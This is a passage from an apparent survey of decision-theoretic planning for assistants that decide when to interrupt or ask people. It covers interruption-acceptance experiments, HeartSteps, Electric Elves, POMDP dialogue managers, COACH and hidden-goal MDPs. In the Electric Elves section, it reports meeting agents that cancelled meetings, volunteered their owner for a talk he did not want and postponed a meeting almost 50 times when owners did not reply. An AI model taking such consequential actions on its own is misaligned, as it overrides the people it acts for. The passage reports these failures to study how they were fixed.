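Twenty-six people played 768 games. They could see the true location of the assistant's goal, so they could in principle work out what an interruption was actually worth to the team. The researchers designed the games so that this value was −1.5, 1, 3.5 or 6 points. The table shows the share of requests people accepted when they knew their partner was a computer.

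| Actual gain to the team | Early in the game | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% |
| 3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% |
| 6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The gain to the team mattered most, and people accepted nearly all the clearly good offers. When the team's gain or loss was small, they also considered how the interruption affected their own part of the score. A person loses less when interrupted late in the game, and with the team's gain fixed at one point, acceptance tripled from early to late in the game. Late in the game, people also accepted two in five requests that hurt the team. Since the score was shared, only the total should have mattered, but the person's own loss predicted acceptance better than the assistant's gain did. When people believed their partner was human, they accepted 72 per cent of the early requests worth one point, compared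 with 27 per cent from a computer.

An assistant that considers only the team's benefit will therefore make requests that people refuse. If q is the probability that the person accepts, G the gain if they do and R the loss if they refuse, asking is worth qG − (1 − q)R. If an accepted request gains one point and a refused one loses half a point, the early request is worth −0.1 and the late one 0.7. The game had no penalty for a refusal, which favoured the assistant. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, later trained a model to predict q from features of the game and each player's habits, and it predicted people's decisions with almost 90 per cent accuracy. However, the 2009 experiment allowed only one interruption per game, so it did not test how people respond to repeated requests.

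### Randomising the prompts

Health researchers had a way to study repetition. Many phone apps prompt people to walk, drink less or take a break, and a designer wants to know whether a prompt at a given moment does any good. In a micro-randomised trial, the app makes a random choice at every decision point, perhaps hundreds of times per person. The effect of prompting at decision point t is

effect(t) = E[outcome soon after t | prompt] − E[outcome soon after t | no prompt]

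Because chance alone decides who gets a prompt and when, busy moments are as likely as idle ones to fall in the prompted group. The researchers can also calculate the prompts' effect separately for mornings and evenings, or for the first week and the last.

Klasnja and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, ran such a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. For six weeks, 44 adults could receive a suggestion at five times of day they had chosen. Each time, the app sent a suggestion to walk (probability 0.3), a suggestion to break up a period of sitting (0.3), or nothing (0.4). The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes.

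Averaged over the whole trial, a suggestion added 35 steps to a base of 253, or 14 per cent, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.06). At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66 per cent. Suggestions to walk worked better, adding 271 steps at first and 59 on average, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. So the effect faded with repetition, and most of it was gone well before the six weeks ended.

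People may have stopped noticing the prompts, grown tired of them, or lost their first enthusiasm for walking more. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the overall decline alone, because the number of past prompts and the number of days in the trial rise together. Randomisation also helps here because some people receive more prompts than others over the same few days by chance, and researchers can compare how they respond to the next one.

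This method comes closer than the others to measuring the effect of an interruption. It works because the person signed up to walk more, so everyone agrees on the outcome, and a phone can count steps. An assistant that offers to rewrite a paragraph has no similar count to check half an hour later. Step counts also miss annoyance, except when it makes people walk less.

### A cost that builds up

A planner has to combine these findings in one number. A simple form, invented here for illustration, is

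C(z, h, b) = c(z) + k · h · (1 − b/B)

The person's current attention is z, and c(z) is the harm done by interrupting it, which might be estimated from prices, sensors or resumption lags. The variable h measures recent interruptions. B is what the help is worth if the person wants it, and b is its expected benefit, so b/B is the probability that they want it. The last factor makes past interruptions count less when the new one is likely to be welcome, and the constant k sets how much they count overall. After each decision, h changes to λh + 1 if the assistant interrupted and to λh if it didn't, with λ between 0 and 1, so old interruptions gradually stop counting.

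The planner's state has to include this h, because two people who are concentrating equally hard will react differently to a question if one of them has just dismissed four others. *I Want It to Do More Than Deliver* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes the same problem on smartphones, where people rely on notifications to manage their tasks and time but often find the continuous stream overwhelming.

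With h in the state, the value of the best policy satisfies

V(z, h, b) = max { b − C(z, h, b) + γ E[V(z′, λh + 1, b′)], γ E[V(z′, λh, b′)] }

where the first option is to interrupt, the second is to stay quiet, and a prime marks the value at the next decision. The assistant should interrupt only if the immediate gain, b − C, is larger than the future value it gives up by raising h.

For example, suppose an assistant faces two decisions in a row, with c(z) = 1, k = 6, B = 10, no earlier interruptions and no discounting. It can offer help with an expected benefit of 3 now, and it knows it can offer help with an expected benefit of 5 next. The first offer has a net value of 3 − 1 = 2, so an assistant following a one-step rule makes it. This raises h to 1, which raises the cost of the second offer from 1 to 4 and reduces its net value to 1. The two offers together yield 3, whereas the second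 alone would have yielded 4 if the assistant had not made the first.

None of the studies above gives values for k and λ. The HeartSteps trial suggests that something like k is well above zero, although the decline there showed up as a smaller benefit rather than a higher cost. This makes no difference to the decision, which depends only on b − C. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes the learning algorithm that the app's team built for its next version. The algorithm's state includes a "dosage", a running total of recent prompts in which older ones count for less, so that the app could account for how a suggestion now might weaken later ones.

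## The 2000s: planners in offices, telephone dialogue and dementia care

The threshold rules of the 1990s specified when an assistant should ask a question, but not what it should do if nobody answered. This became a practical problem in 2000, when a research group at the University of Southern California let a software system called Electric Elves manage its meetings. Each person in the group had an agent called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its owner's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its owner to give research talks.

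*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes Friday's hardest decision, which was whether the owner would get to a meeting on time. The owner usually had better information about this than Friday did. But an owner who was away from their desk might not reply, leaving colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

### Electric Elves and the unanswered question

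The first version of Friday learned rules from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, asked the owner what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It built two decision trees from the answers, one to choose an action and one to choose whether to ask. When the second tree led it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone.

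Once the agents ran around the clock, they made some mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and once volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The trees did not factor in how much harm a wrong action would do, so when time ran out, the agent would cancel as readily as it would choose a short delay. The trees also handled each decision separately. A five-minute delay is reasonable when someone is running slightly late, but the agent could not work out that one long delay would have been better than 50 short ones.

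Scerri and his co-authors replaced the rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are plans for who should have control of a decision and for how long. In their notation, H means that the person decides, A means that the agent decides, and D means that the agent changes the arrangement to allow more time, usually by delaying the meeting. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes, and decides if no answer comes. The failed version had only this strategy for questions. Under HDA, the agent would ask, delay the meeting if no answer came, and then decide.

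The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and how much harm the waiting does. For asking and then deciding at time T, it is

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) · [Q(agent) − W(T)]

where the integral runs from 0 to T, P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W(t) is the cost of having kept everyone waiting until t.

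In an invented example, the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 4. The person answers within five minutes with probability 0.6, and in the five minutes after that with probability 0.2. Making colleagues wait five minutes subtracts 1 from the value of the decision, and making them wait ten minutes subtracts 5. For simplicity, each answer arrives at the end of its five-minute period.

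- If the agent decides at once, the result is worth 4.
- If it asks and waits five minutes, the result is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6.
- If it waits ten minutes, the result is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 6.2.
- If it waits five minutes and then postpones the meeting, at a cost of 1.5, its colleagues can leave the room and the second five minutes of waiting cost nothing. The result is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 7.2.

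Postponing is best here because the person may well answer in the extra time. Scerri and colleagues show that postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. Extra time does not help if the person is about to answer anyway or has left their phone at home.

They also work out that the agent should stop waiting and take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own. If that harm grows at a constant rate and an answer is equally likely in every minute, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. When people are waiting in a meeting room, the harm grows faster and faster, so the agent should eventually decide for itself.

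Their estimates for the office varied greatly with the situation. For a small meeting with the person at their desk, deciding at once scored 14.8, asking first and then deciding scored 41.9, and asking and waiting forever scored −277. For a large meeting where the person had only a passive part and was away from the department, asking first and deciding at once both scored 14.6.

### What planning changed

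The new Friday chose among strategies using an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting. The states covered the time, the owner's location, any reply and the current schedule. The agent could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, or announce that its owner would or would not attend. Each delay of the same meeting carried a higher penalty than the last, and the model allowed at most three. Owners could add their own prohibitions, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner then avoided any action that might lead to a forbidden state.

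In one of the resulting policies, Friday first asks its owner. If the owner doesn't answer, Friday waits, and if the owner is still elsewhere as the meeting approaches, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes.

When the researchers raised the penalty for delaying a meeting, the number of states in which Friday asked its owner first rose and then fell. Friday can safely order a delay that hardly matters and rule out one that would be very harmful, so the owner's opinion is most useful in between. Raising the penalty for mistakes therefore doesn't always make an assistant ask more.

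Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most people, about half their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agent made at least half of those changes by itself. None of the earlier disasters happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

Seven months of daily use is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but the users included the people who had built the system, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Unlike the old version, the new one both counted the harm of mistakes and looked ahead. Looking ahead clearly matters for the 50 delays, but counting the harm alone might have saved the meeting with the director.

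Friday turned out not to need a planner for one of its tasks, running auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. It had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the group's leader to choose. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the best strategy was always the same. Three lines of code that waited and then decided would have closed the auctions within a few hours of when the MDP did. But in simulations with randomly generated decision-makers and penalties, the best strategy handed over control more than once in 70 per cent of cases.

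People also adapted to their agents. Some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not conclude they were late and postpone the meeting. The MDP treated the owner's movements as chance events with fixed probabilities, so it could not predict that people would adapt.

The office system lost most of its users when students graduated and staff moved. The researchers also built a travel-monitoring version and installed it at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write in *Beyond the Elves* that things there "did not go exactly as planned".

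### Mishearing on the telephone

The MDP assumed that any answer an owner gave Friday was correct and that Friday had understood it. A telephone system that relies on speech recognition can't assume this. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) describes speech recognition errors as ubiquitous and impossible to detect reliably, so the state of the conversation is always uncertain to a dialogue system.

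Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, handled speech recognition errors by making the user's intention the hidden state of a POMDP. Under the same noise, their manager made fewer mistakes than one based on an MDP, and it changed its policy automatically as recognition got worse. Jason Williams and Steve Young developed similar POMDP managers for telephone dialogue in a 2007 paper.

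An invented example shows how such a manager chooses between confirming and acting. A ticket line sells journeys to Boston and Austin, which callers request equally often. Each time the system asks for the destination, it recognizes the city correctly with probability 0.8. The reward is 10 for a correct booking, −30 for a wrong one, and −1 for each question.

After the system hears "Boston" once, its belief in Boston is 0.8. Booking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Suppose the system could ask only once more and then had to book. The second answer would move the belief just as the cook's next action did, to 0.94 with probability 0.68 or back to 0.5 with probability 0.32. Booking would then be worth 7.65 or −10, so asking would be worth 0.68 × 7.65 − 0.32 × 10 − 1 = 1. Because this is less than 2, a system that looks only one question ahead books the ticket now and is wrong one time in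 five.

A planner that can keep asking does not have to gamble when the two answers disagree, because it can ask again. For this planner, confirming is worth 5.7 instead of 1. The best policy is to book once the system has heard one city twice more often than the other:

| Book once one city leads by | Questions on average | Wrong bookings | Value | Value if the system hears correctly only 70% of the time |
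|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6% | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The first four columns assume that the system hears correctly 80 per cent of the time. On a worse line, at 70 per cent, the best policy requires a lead of three. The planner finds this rule from the changed probability, so the designer does not have to write it. But the policy's value is only 0.7, and the caller would face more than six questions on average. If transferring the call to a human operator is worth more than 0.7, the system should transfer it as soon as the call begins.

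Real systems have many more than two goals. With 1,000 stations there are 999,000 possible journeys, and the system needs a probability for each. According to Williams, work on "toy" dialogue systems confirmed the benefits of POMDPs but also exposed difficulties in applying them directly. Young, Gašić and colleagues explain in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013) that computing the exact model and policy is intractable, so practical systems depend on approximations. They accepted approximations because a POMDP handles recognition errors and removes much of the work of writing dialogue rules by hand.

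Roy, Pineau and Thrun also worked on Nursebot, a mobile robot that reminded older people of upcoming events. Its controller used the same kind of reasoning to choose between gathering information and carrying out a task. The team tested it in a nursing home and reported that it worked well with the older people there. But its reminders were about the day's schedule, and someone with dementia may also need help with the steps of a task, such as remembering to use soap when washing.

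### COACH: prompts at the sink

COACH, a system developed in Toronto, guides people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracks their hands and the towel, and a recorded voice prompts them if they get stuck.

In 2005 Boger, Poupart and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, expressed the system's goals as points. The system gained 300 points when the person finished the whole task and 3 for each new step. It lost 4, 5 or 7 points for each prompt, with more detailed prompts losing more. If nothing else changed, the most detailed prompt was therefore worth giving when it raised the chance of finishing by more than 7/300, or about 2.3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values by hand after talking to caregivers and examining the policies that different values produced.

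They solved the problem both as an MDP, which assumed that the camera was always right, and as a POMDP, which allowed for errors and for people who respond slowly. In a simulation with a noisy camera, the POMDP policy scored 100.1 and the MDP policy 95.6. If someone had not reacted to a recent prompt, the MDP policy repeated it, while the POMDP policy repeated it only if the person was probably responsive and otherwise gave them more time.

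Before trying the system on patients, the researchers had an actor play someone with dementia. A caregiver prompted the actor, sometimes in her own way and sometimes by reading out the MDP's prompts. Thirty other caregivers then rated videos of six sessions. None of them suspected that a computer was involved, but on average they preferred the caregiver's own prompts on all five criteria, including timing and level of detail.

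Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe the POMDP that COACH used in its next trial. It kept a belief about several things that the camera could not show directly:

- Progress is how far the person has got: whether their hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is on. A separate variable covers what the person is doing at the moment.
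- Awareness is whether the person knows what they are doing. It can change at any time during a wash.
- Responsiveness is the kind of prompt the person will follow, if any. It stays the same during a wash but can differ from day to day.
- Dementia level stays the same throughout the trial, so the model can refine its estimate from one wash to the next.

COACH could do nothing, give a prompt or call the caregiver. A minimal prompt was a short instruction such as "Use the soap now", a more detailed one added the person's name and said where the soap was, and the most detailed one also played a video. More detailed prompts had higher penalties, because they may make people feel less independent. The penalty for any prompt was higher if the person was aware of what they were doing, and the penalty for calling the caregiver was high if the person was aware or responsive. Two prompts in a row carried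 an extra penalty, which is a simple way to represent the burden of interruptions building up.

The model had 207,360 states, and computing an approximate policy took 42 hours. This happened before the trial, so at the sink the system only had to update its belief and look up the action.

In one session, a woman rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. After 31 seconds COACH gave a minimal prompt, which she ignored. This raised the estimated probability that she needed a detailed prompt, so COACH played the video. When she ignored that too, the estimated probability that she was unresponsive rose, and COACH called the caregiver a little over a minute after the session began. The caregiver pointed to the soap and the woman used it.

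### The trial with six people

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports the results for six residents of a care home in Toronto. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. In weeks 1–2 and 5–6, a caregiver helped them as usual. In weeks 3–4 and 7–8, COACH guided them while the caregiver waited outside, and she came in only if COACH called her or she saw that a resident needed her.

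The five people with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more steps without the caregiver when they had COACH, and needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with her. The table gives averages per wash, and each wash has five steps. The test is a standard 30-point examination in which lower scores mean greater impairment.

| Person (test score) | Steps alone, without COACH | Steps alone, with COACH | Caregiver interactions, without COACH | Caregiver interactions, with COACH |
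|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 88 (4, severe) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| Woman, 73 (15) | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 92 (12) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Man, 81 (20) | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| Woman, 87 (13) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 89 (11) | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

The 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man account for 93 per cent of the fall in interactions. Two of the others already hardly needed the caregiver. The 89-year-old often skipped the soap and ignored COACH's prompts to use it, but complied when a human asked. Her perfect score for steps done alone seems inconsistent with almost two caregiver interactions per wash. The woman with severe dementia did more steps alone but needed as much help as before.

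Because the fortnights alternated, practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The 92-year-old managed 3.6 steps at first, 5.0 with COACH, 4.5 without it and 5.0 with it again. But the caregiver also stood outside when COACH was running, with instructions to stay there. Mihailidis and colleagues note that people sometimes resumed the task after a pause longer than most caregivers would tolerate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving people alone for longer. This can't be ruled out because the trial had no phase in which the caregiver waited outside without COACH running.

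COACH gave 147 prompts when someone needed one and 152 when nobody did. The paper's figure of 78 per cent correct actions includes the times when COACH rightly stayed silent. People completed the step after only 30 of the correct prompts, though more than half of the ignored prompts were to the woman with severe dementia. The 87-year-old, who needed almost no help, would tell the machine to shut up. Unneeded prompts also sometimes confused people or led them to repeat steps.

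More than a third of the unneeded prompts had the same cause. The designers had made COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back towards "not washed", so that the system could recover if it misclassified someone as done. When people took a long time to dry their hands, the belief drifted far enough for COACH to tell them to use the soap. The team's remedy was to have COACH stop giving guidance once its belief that the hands were clean and dry passed a threshold.

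In the abstract of their 2010 journal paper, Hoey and colleagues mention a ten-week trial with seven people. The body of the paper describes eight weeks and six people, with the same test scores as in the 2008 report, so this was the same trial.

### How much did the planner contribute?

COACH went through three versions, each with a different planner. Ten people tried the first, which combined neural networks with handwritten rules. Four tried the second, which used an MDP, and six tried the third, which used a POMDP. People completed about 25 per cent more steps without a caregiver in the first trial and 11 per cent more in the POMDP trial. The later result is therefore no evidence that the POMDP was better than the earlier planners. Because the participants differed, the comparison does not show that the simple rules were better either.

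The simulations also provide little evidence that the POMDP policy was better than simpler ones. Hoey and colleagues compared it with a few handwritten thresholds applied to the same belief. The POMDP averaged 4.8 points and the thresholds 4.6, a difference that was not significant. A policy that acted on the single most likely state averaged 2.9, but its scores varied so widely that this difference was not significant either. With perfect knowledge of the person's state, a planner could have scored 7.9. The simulated people behaved exactly as the POMDP assumed, which should have favoured it.

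The POMDP scored about 3.7 in the real trial, based on one person's annotations of the videos. That is nearly 80 per cent of its simulated score, so the handmade model described the task fairly well. It was less accurate for some people than for others, since individual scores ranged from 0.5 to 11.8.

The case for planning many steps ahead is therefore stronger for office scheduling and telephone dialogue than for helping people with dementia wash their hands. Friday's 50 delays and the ticket line's early booking resulted directly from looking only one step ahead. In handwashing, most of the difficulty lay in knowing what the person had done and whether they would listen, and better planning could not make up for wrong beliefs about either.

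Mihailidis and colleagues planned further trials in people's homes from 2009. The University of Waterloo's project page lists later work, including versions of COACH that adapt to the person's emotions and a 2016 study of how older people interpret prompts from virtual humans. The page also lists toothbrushing, using the toilet and powered wheelchairs as proposed applications of the method, and it still has a call for partners who could help turn COACH into a commercial product.

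Each new task would need its own steps, probabilities and costs, and specifying these for COACH took several years. An assistant that covered all of the tasks would also have to work out which one the person had in mind. COACH didn't have to, because the caregiver always asked people to wash their hands. Hidden-goal MDPs, which began to appear in 2007, treat the task as unknown.

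## 2007 to 2014: a general model of helping someone whose goal is hidden

Friday's planner worked only for meetings and COACH's only for handwashing. In 2007, Fern and colleagues proposed one model for all such assistants. A designer would describe the surroundings, the person and the goals the person might have, and a general method would work out how to help. They called the model an "assistant POMDP". *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) renamed it the hidden-goal MDP and analysed how hard it is to solve. The 2014 journal article combined the theory and the experiments.

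### The hidden-goal MDP

A hidden-goal MDP has states, a finite list of possible goals, separate sets of actions for the person and the assistant, transition probabilities and rewards. It also includes a human model, which is the person's policy, and the probabilities of each starting state and each goal. The rewards measure how well things go for the person, so the assistant has no separate objective.

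Each episode starts with a randomly chosen goal, which stays the same until the end. The person and the assistant take turns. Both see the whole state of the world and each other's actions, but only the person knows the goal. The assistant can skip its turn, which lets the person act again. The episode ends when either of them reaches the goal or time runs out.

The person's policy doesn't have to be good, but it depends only on the goal and the present state, not on what happened before. The assistant has to remember the person's past actions, because one from much earlier may still be the best evidence of the goal.

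If the assistant knew the goal was soup, it would face an ordinary MDP, with the cook's behaviour as part of the environment. A hidden-goal MDP with ten dishes is therefore a set of ten MDPs with the same states, and the assistant acts in one of them without knowing which.

### Why exact planning is hard

Fern and Tadepalli proved that this problem is as hard as a general POMDP in the worst case. It looks much easier because only the goal is hidden, the goal never changes during an episode, and everything the person does may be evidence about it. But deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

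The result holds even in a deterministic world, where the effect of every action is certain. Determinism makes the same question easier for POMDPs in general, but not here, because the person may still act at random.

The proof turns a logic problem into an assistance problem. One example is the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. The person secretly picks one of the two bracketed clauses as the goal and sets x by tossing a coin. The assistant then sets y, and scores 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 otherwise. It can always score 1 by making y the opposite of x, since both clauses are then true. If it had to set y before seeing x, its best expected score would be 0.75.

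In general, the assistant can expect a reward of 1 only if the whole statement is true. A planner that could always find the best expected reward could therefore determine whether any statement of this form is true, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate. Determining this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

The person in this proof behaves oddly, because the coin tosses give no information about the goal until it is too late to help. A cook who reaches for a pot reveals far more about the goal. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect a method that is fast and exact for every hidden-goal MDP, but it does not show that helping a cook is difficult. Fern and Tadepalli then looked for restrictions on the person that would let a simple rule do well.

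### Help that costs nothing to refuse

The restricted model is called a helper-action MDP. For each action the person might take, the assistant has a matching offer. For example, when the person is about to open a folder, the assistant can offer a shortcut to it. The reward is 1 if the person then takes the matching action. Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the person carries on as if the assistant had done nothing.

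For each state and goal, the person considers certain actions acceptable and takes only those. The model assumes that the person always accepts an offer of an acceptable action and that offering an unacceptable one does no harm. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so any other assistant's regret is the number of its offers the person refuses.

The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. For each offer it could make, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the offer would suit, and it makes the offer with the highest total. This is a crude use of the evidence, since an action either removes a goal from the list or changes nothing. If getting out a pot made soup four times as likely as salad, it would not affect the assistant's choice unless it ruled salad out.

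Even so, the number of refusals is limited. Let M be the total prior probability of the listed goals. The assistant offers action a, which suits listed goals with total probability m. The person refuses and takes action b instead.

- If m is at least M/2, the refusal removes every goal that a suits, because a person with one of those goals would have accepted. At most M/2 remains.
- If m is less than M/2, then b suits listed goals with a total of at most m, since the assistant would otherwise have offered b. Only goals that b suits can stay on the list, so less than M/2 remains.

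Each refusal therefore at least halves M, which starts at 1. After n refusals, the goals on the list have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The person's true goal g is always among them, so its own prior probability P(g) cannot be more than 1/2ⁿ. This means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. Fern and Tadepalli find this limit natural because a person who told the assistant the goal as efficiently as possible would have to convey about that much information.

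With eight equally likely folders, P(g) is 1/8 and the person refuses at most three offers, no matter how many steps it takes to reach the folder. With 226 equally likely folders, the limit is seven. If half of all visits are to one folder, a person going to it refuses at most one offer.

The assistant doesn't need to know the true frequencies. If it treats all the goals as equally likely, the number of refusals never exceeds the logarithm of the number of goals, whichever goal the person has. A bad estimate of the frequencies can be worse than treating the goals as equally likely. For example, if the assistant gives a folder a prior probability of 1/64 when its true frequency is 1/8, the limit for that folder rises from three refusals to six.

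How close this comes to the best possible result depends on how the goals branch. If the eight folders lie at the ends of a tree in which the person chooses left or right three times, with both directions equally likely each time, any assistant will average at least 1.5 refusals. Suppose instead that each folder on the way contains one possible destination and one further folder that holds all the remaining destinations. The assistant keeps offering the further folder, and the first refusal reveals the person's destination.

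Fern and Tadepalli also proved that the rule earns the highest possible expected reward when the person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal. Such a person will do the same thing whatever the assistant offers. The assistant can't learn more by choosing a different offer, so it does best by making the one most likely to succeed.

### No reason to stay silent

In a helper-action MDP, an offer earns 1 or 0 and doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant never has a reason to do nothing, even when its offer is almost certainly wrong. The limit on refusals does not apply to a person who minds being offered the wrong thing.

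Suppose each refused offer does the person c units of harm. In the balanced tree of eight folders, the person accepts half the offers, so an assistant that always makes an offer has an expected net benefit of 1.5 − 1.5c. If a refused offer does more harm than an accepted one does good, the person is better off without the assistant, even though they refuse at most three offers.

Fern and Tadepalli give autocomplete and Microsoft's paperclip as examples that fit the model. Autocomplete fits fairly well, since people can usually type past a wrong suggestion, but the paperclip doesn't, because much of the annoyance it caused came from unwanted offers. In *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces*, Hui, Gustafson and colleagues argue that assistants based on decision theory need a separate model of the costs of interaction, which different people perceive differently.

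The assumption that people always accept good help is also doubtful. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people use bad assistance too much and good assistance too little. The proof fails if the person overlooks even one good offer, because the assistant would treat the refusal as certain evidence and permanently remove the true goal from its list.

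### A practical planner

For hidden-goal MDPs in general, Fern and colleagues gave up guarantees to build a planner fast enough to use. POMDP solvers were too slow because the assistant keeps revising its model of the person, and each revision creates a new POMDP to solve. Their planner updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, then chooses the assistant's action with a heuristic.

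The human model starts from the Boltzmann formula. The assistant treats the formula's probabilities as if they came from a certain number of earlier observations, then adds its actual observations. For example, if that number is 10 and the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that a cook who wants soup will take the pot, the assistant starts as if it had seen this cook take the pot eight times and the bowl twice. If the cook then takes the bowl on five soup days in a row, the estimate for the pot falls from 0.8 to 8/15, or about 0.53. The assistant updates its estimates at the end of each episode, when it can see which goal the person reached.

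To choose an action, the planner uses QMDP, a shortcut that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, had applied to POMDPs in general. The value of action a in state s is

H(s, a) = Σ P(g) Q(s, a, g)

where P(g) is the current belief in goal g and the sum runs over all goals. Q(s, a, g) is what the assistant could expect from taking action a now and helping as well as possible from then on, if it knew that the goal was g. This requires solving one ordinary MDP for each goal, which is much easier than solving a POMDP.

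Even the MDPs can be too large to solve. An early version of the kitchen game in the experiments had about 140,000 states. In such cases, the planner can use rollouts, which simulate what happens after an action. For each goal, it simulates one helpful action, then simulates the person finishing the task alone several times and averages the results.

The assistant can also look a few steps ahead. For each action it might take, it samples some of the person's possible responses, updates its belief after each one, and repeats this to a fixed depth. At the end of each branch, it uses QMDP or rollouts. Computation time grows exponentially with the depth.

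Fern and colleagues expected the shortcuts to work because people who pursue a goal soon reveal it. An assistant that can learn the goal by watching has little need to plan how to discover it.

### Why QMDP never asks

QMDP values each action as if all uncertainty would vanish after one step. In the soup-or-salad example, with a belief of 0.8 in soup, fetching stock is still worth 4 and asking is still worth 7 (10 for the right help, minus 3 for the question). But waiting is now worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, because QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal at the next step and subtracts only 0.5 for the delay.

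The 9.5 and the 7 don't change with the assistant's belief, so it never asks. It waits until it assigns one dish a probability above 0.983, and then helps.

This works well while the cook is busy. Suppose every action is as informative as taking the pot, and the assistant can keep watching indefinitely. It fetches the stock once actions suggesting soup outnumber those suggesting salad by three, which brings its belief in soup to 0.985. Waiting is worth about 7.6 after accounting for delays and occasional mistakes. QMDP overvalues it by almost 2, but waiting is still the best choice. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, note that QMDP cannot produce policies that act to gain information, but that it can work surprisingly well.

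Now suppose the cook stands still, which is equally likely whether the cook wants soup or salad. The assistant's belief stays at 0.8. QMDP still values waiting at 9.5 at every step, so the assistant keeps waiting for as long as the cook stands still, and it loses another 0.5 with each step. After six steps it has lost as much as it would have by asking, without learning anything.

An assistant that uses only rollouts doesn't ask either, but for the opposite reason. It evaluates each action as if it will never act again afterwards, so an answer seems useless and it calculates that asking is worth −3. This also makes it help on weaker evidence, because the only alternative it considers to helping now is leaving the cook alone for good, which is worth 0. It fetches stock whenever it puts the probability of soup above two thirds. At 0.8 it does so without asking, although asking would have been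 worth more.

Fern and colleagues left questions out of their experiments but expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle them. In the soup-or-salad example, one step is enough with rollouts, because the planner then takes into account that it could use the answer, and it values asking at 7. With QMDP at the end of each branch, one step of look-ahead reduces the value of waiting only from 9.5 to 9. If the cook stands still, the planner has to look six steps ahead before asking has the highest value.

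In *POMCoP*, Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez built computer-controlled partners for cooperative games. Their planner accounts for how each action will change its belief about the human player's intentions, so it can choose an action that reveals them. QMDP, which does not plan to gather information, is still in use. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses it to choose how to help a person whose goal remains uncertain.

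### Twelve students, doors and recipes

Fern and colleagues tested the planner on 12 computer science graduate students in two simple games. The researchers set the goals themselves because, according to a 2006 version of the work, people in earlier, informal studies had changed their goals halfway through.

In the doorman game, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood or gold. Each square had four doors, and the player had to open one before moving through it. After each of the player's actions, the assistant could open a door or do nothing. Doing nothing was never the better choice, since opening the wrong door did no harm.

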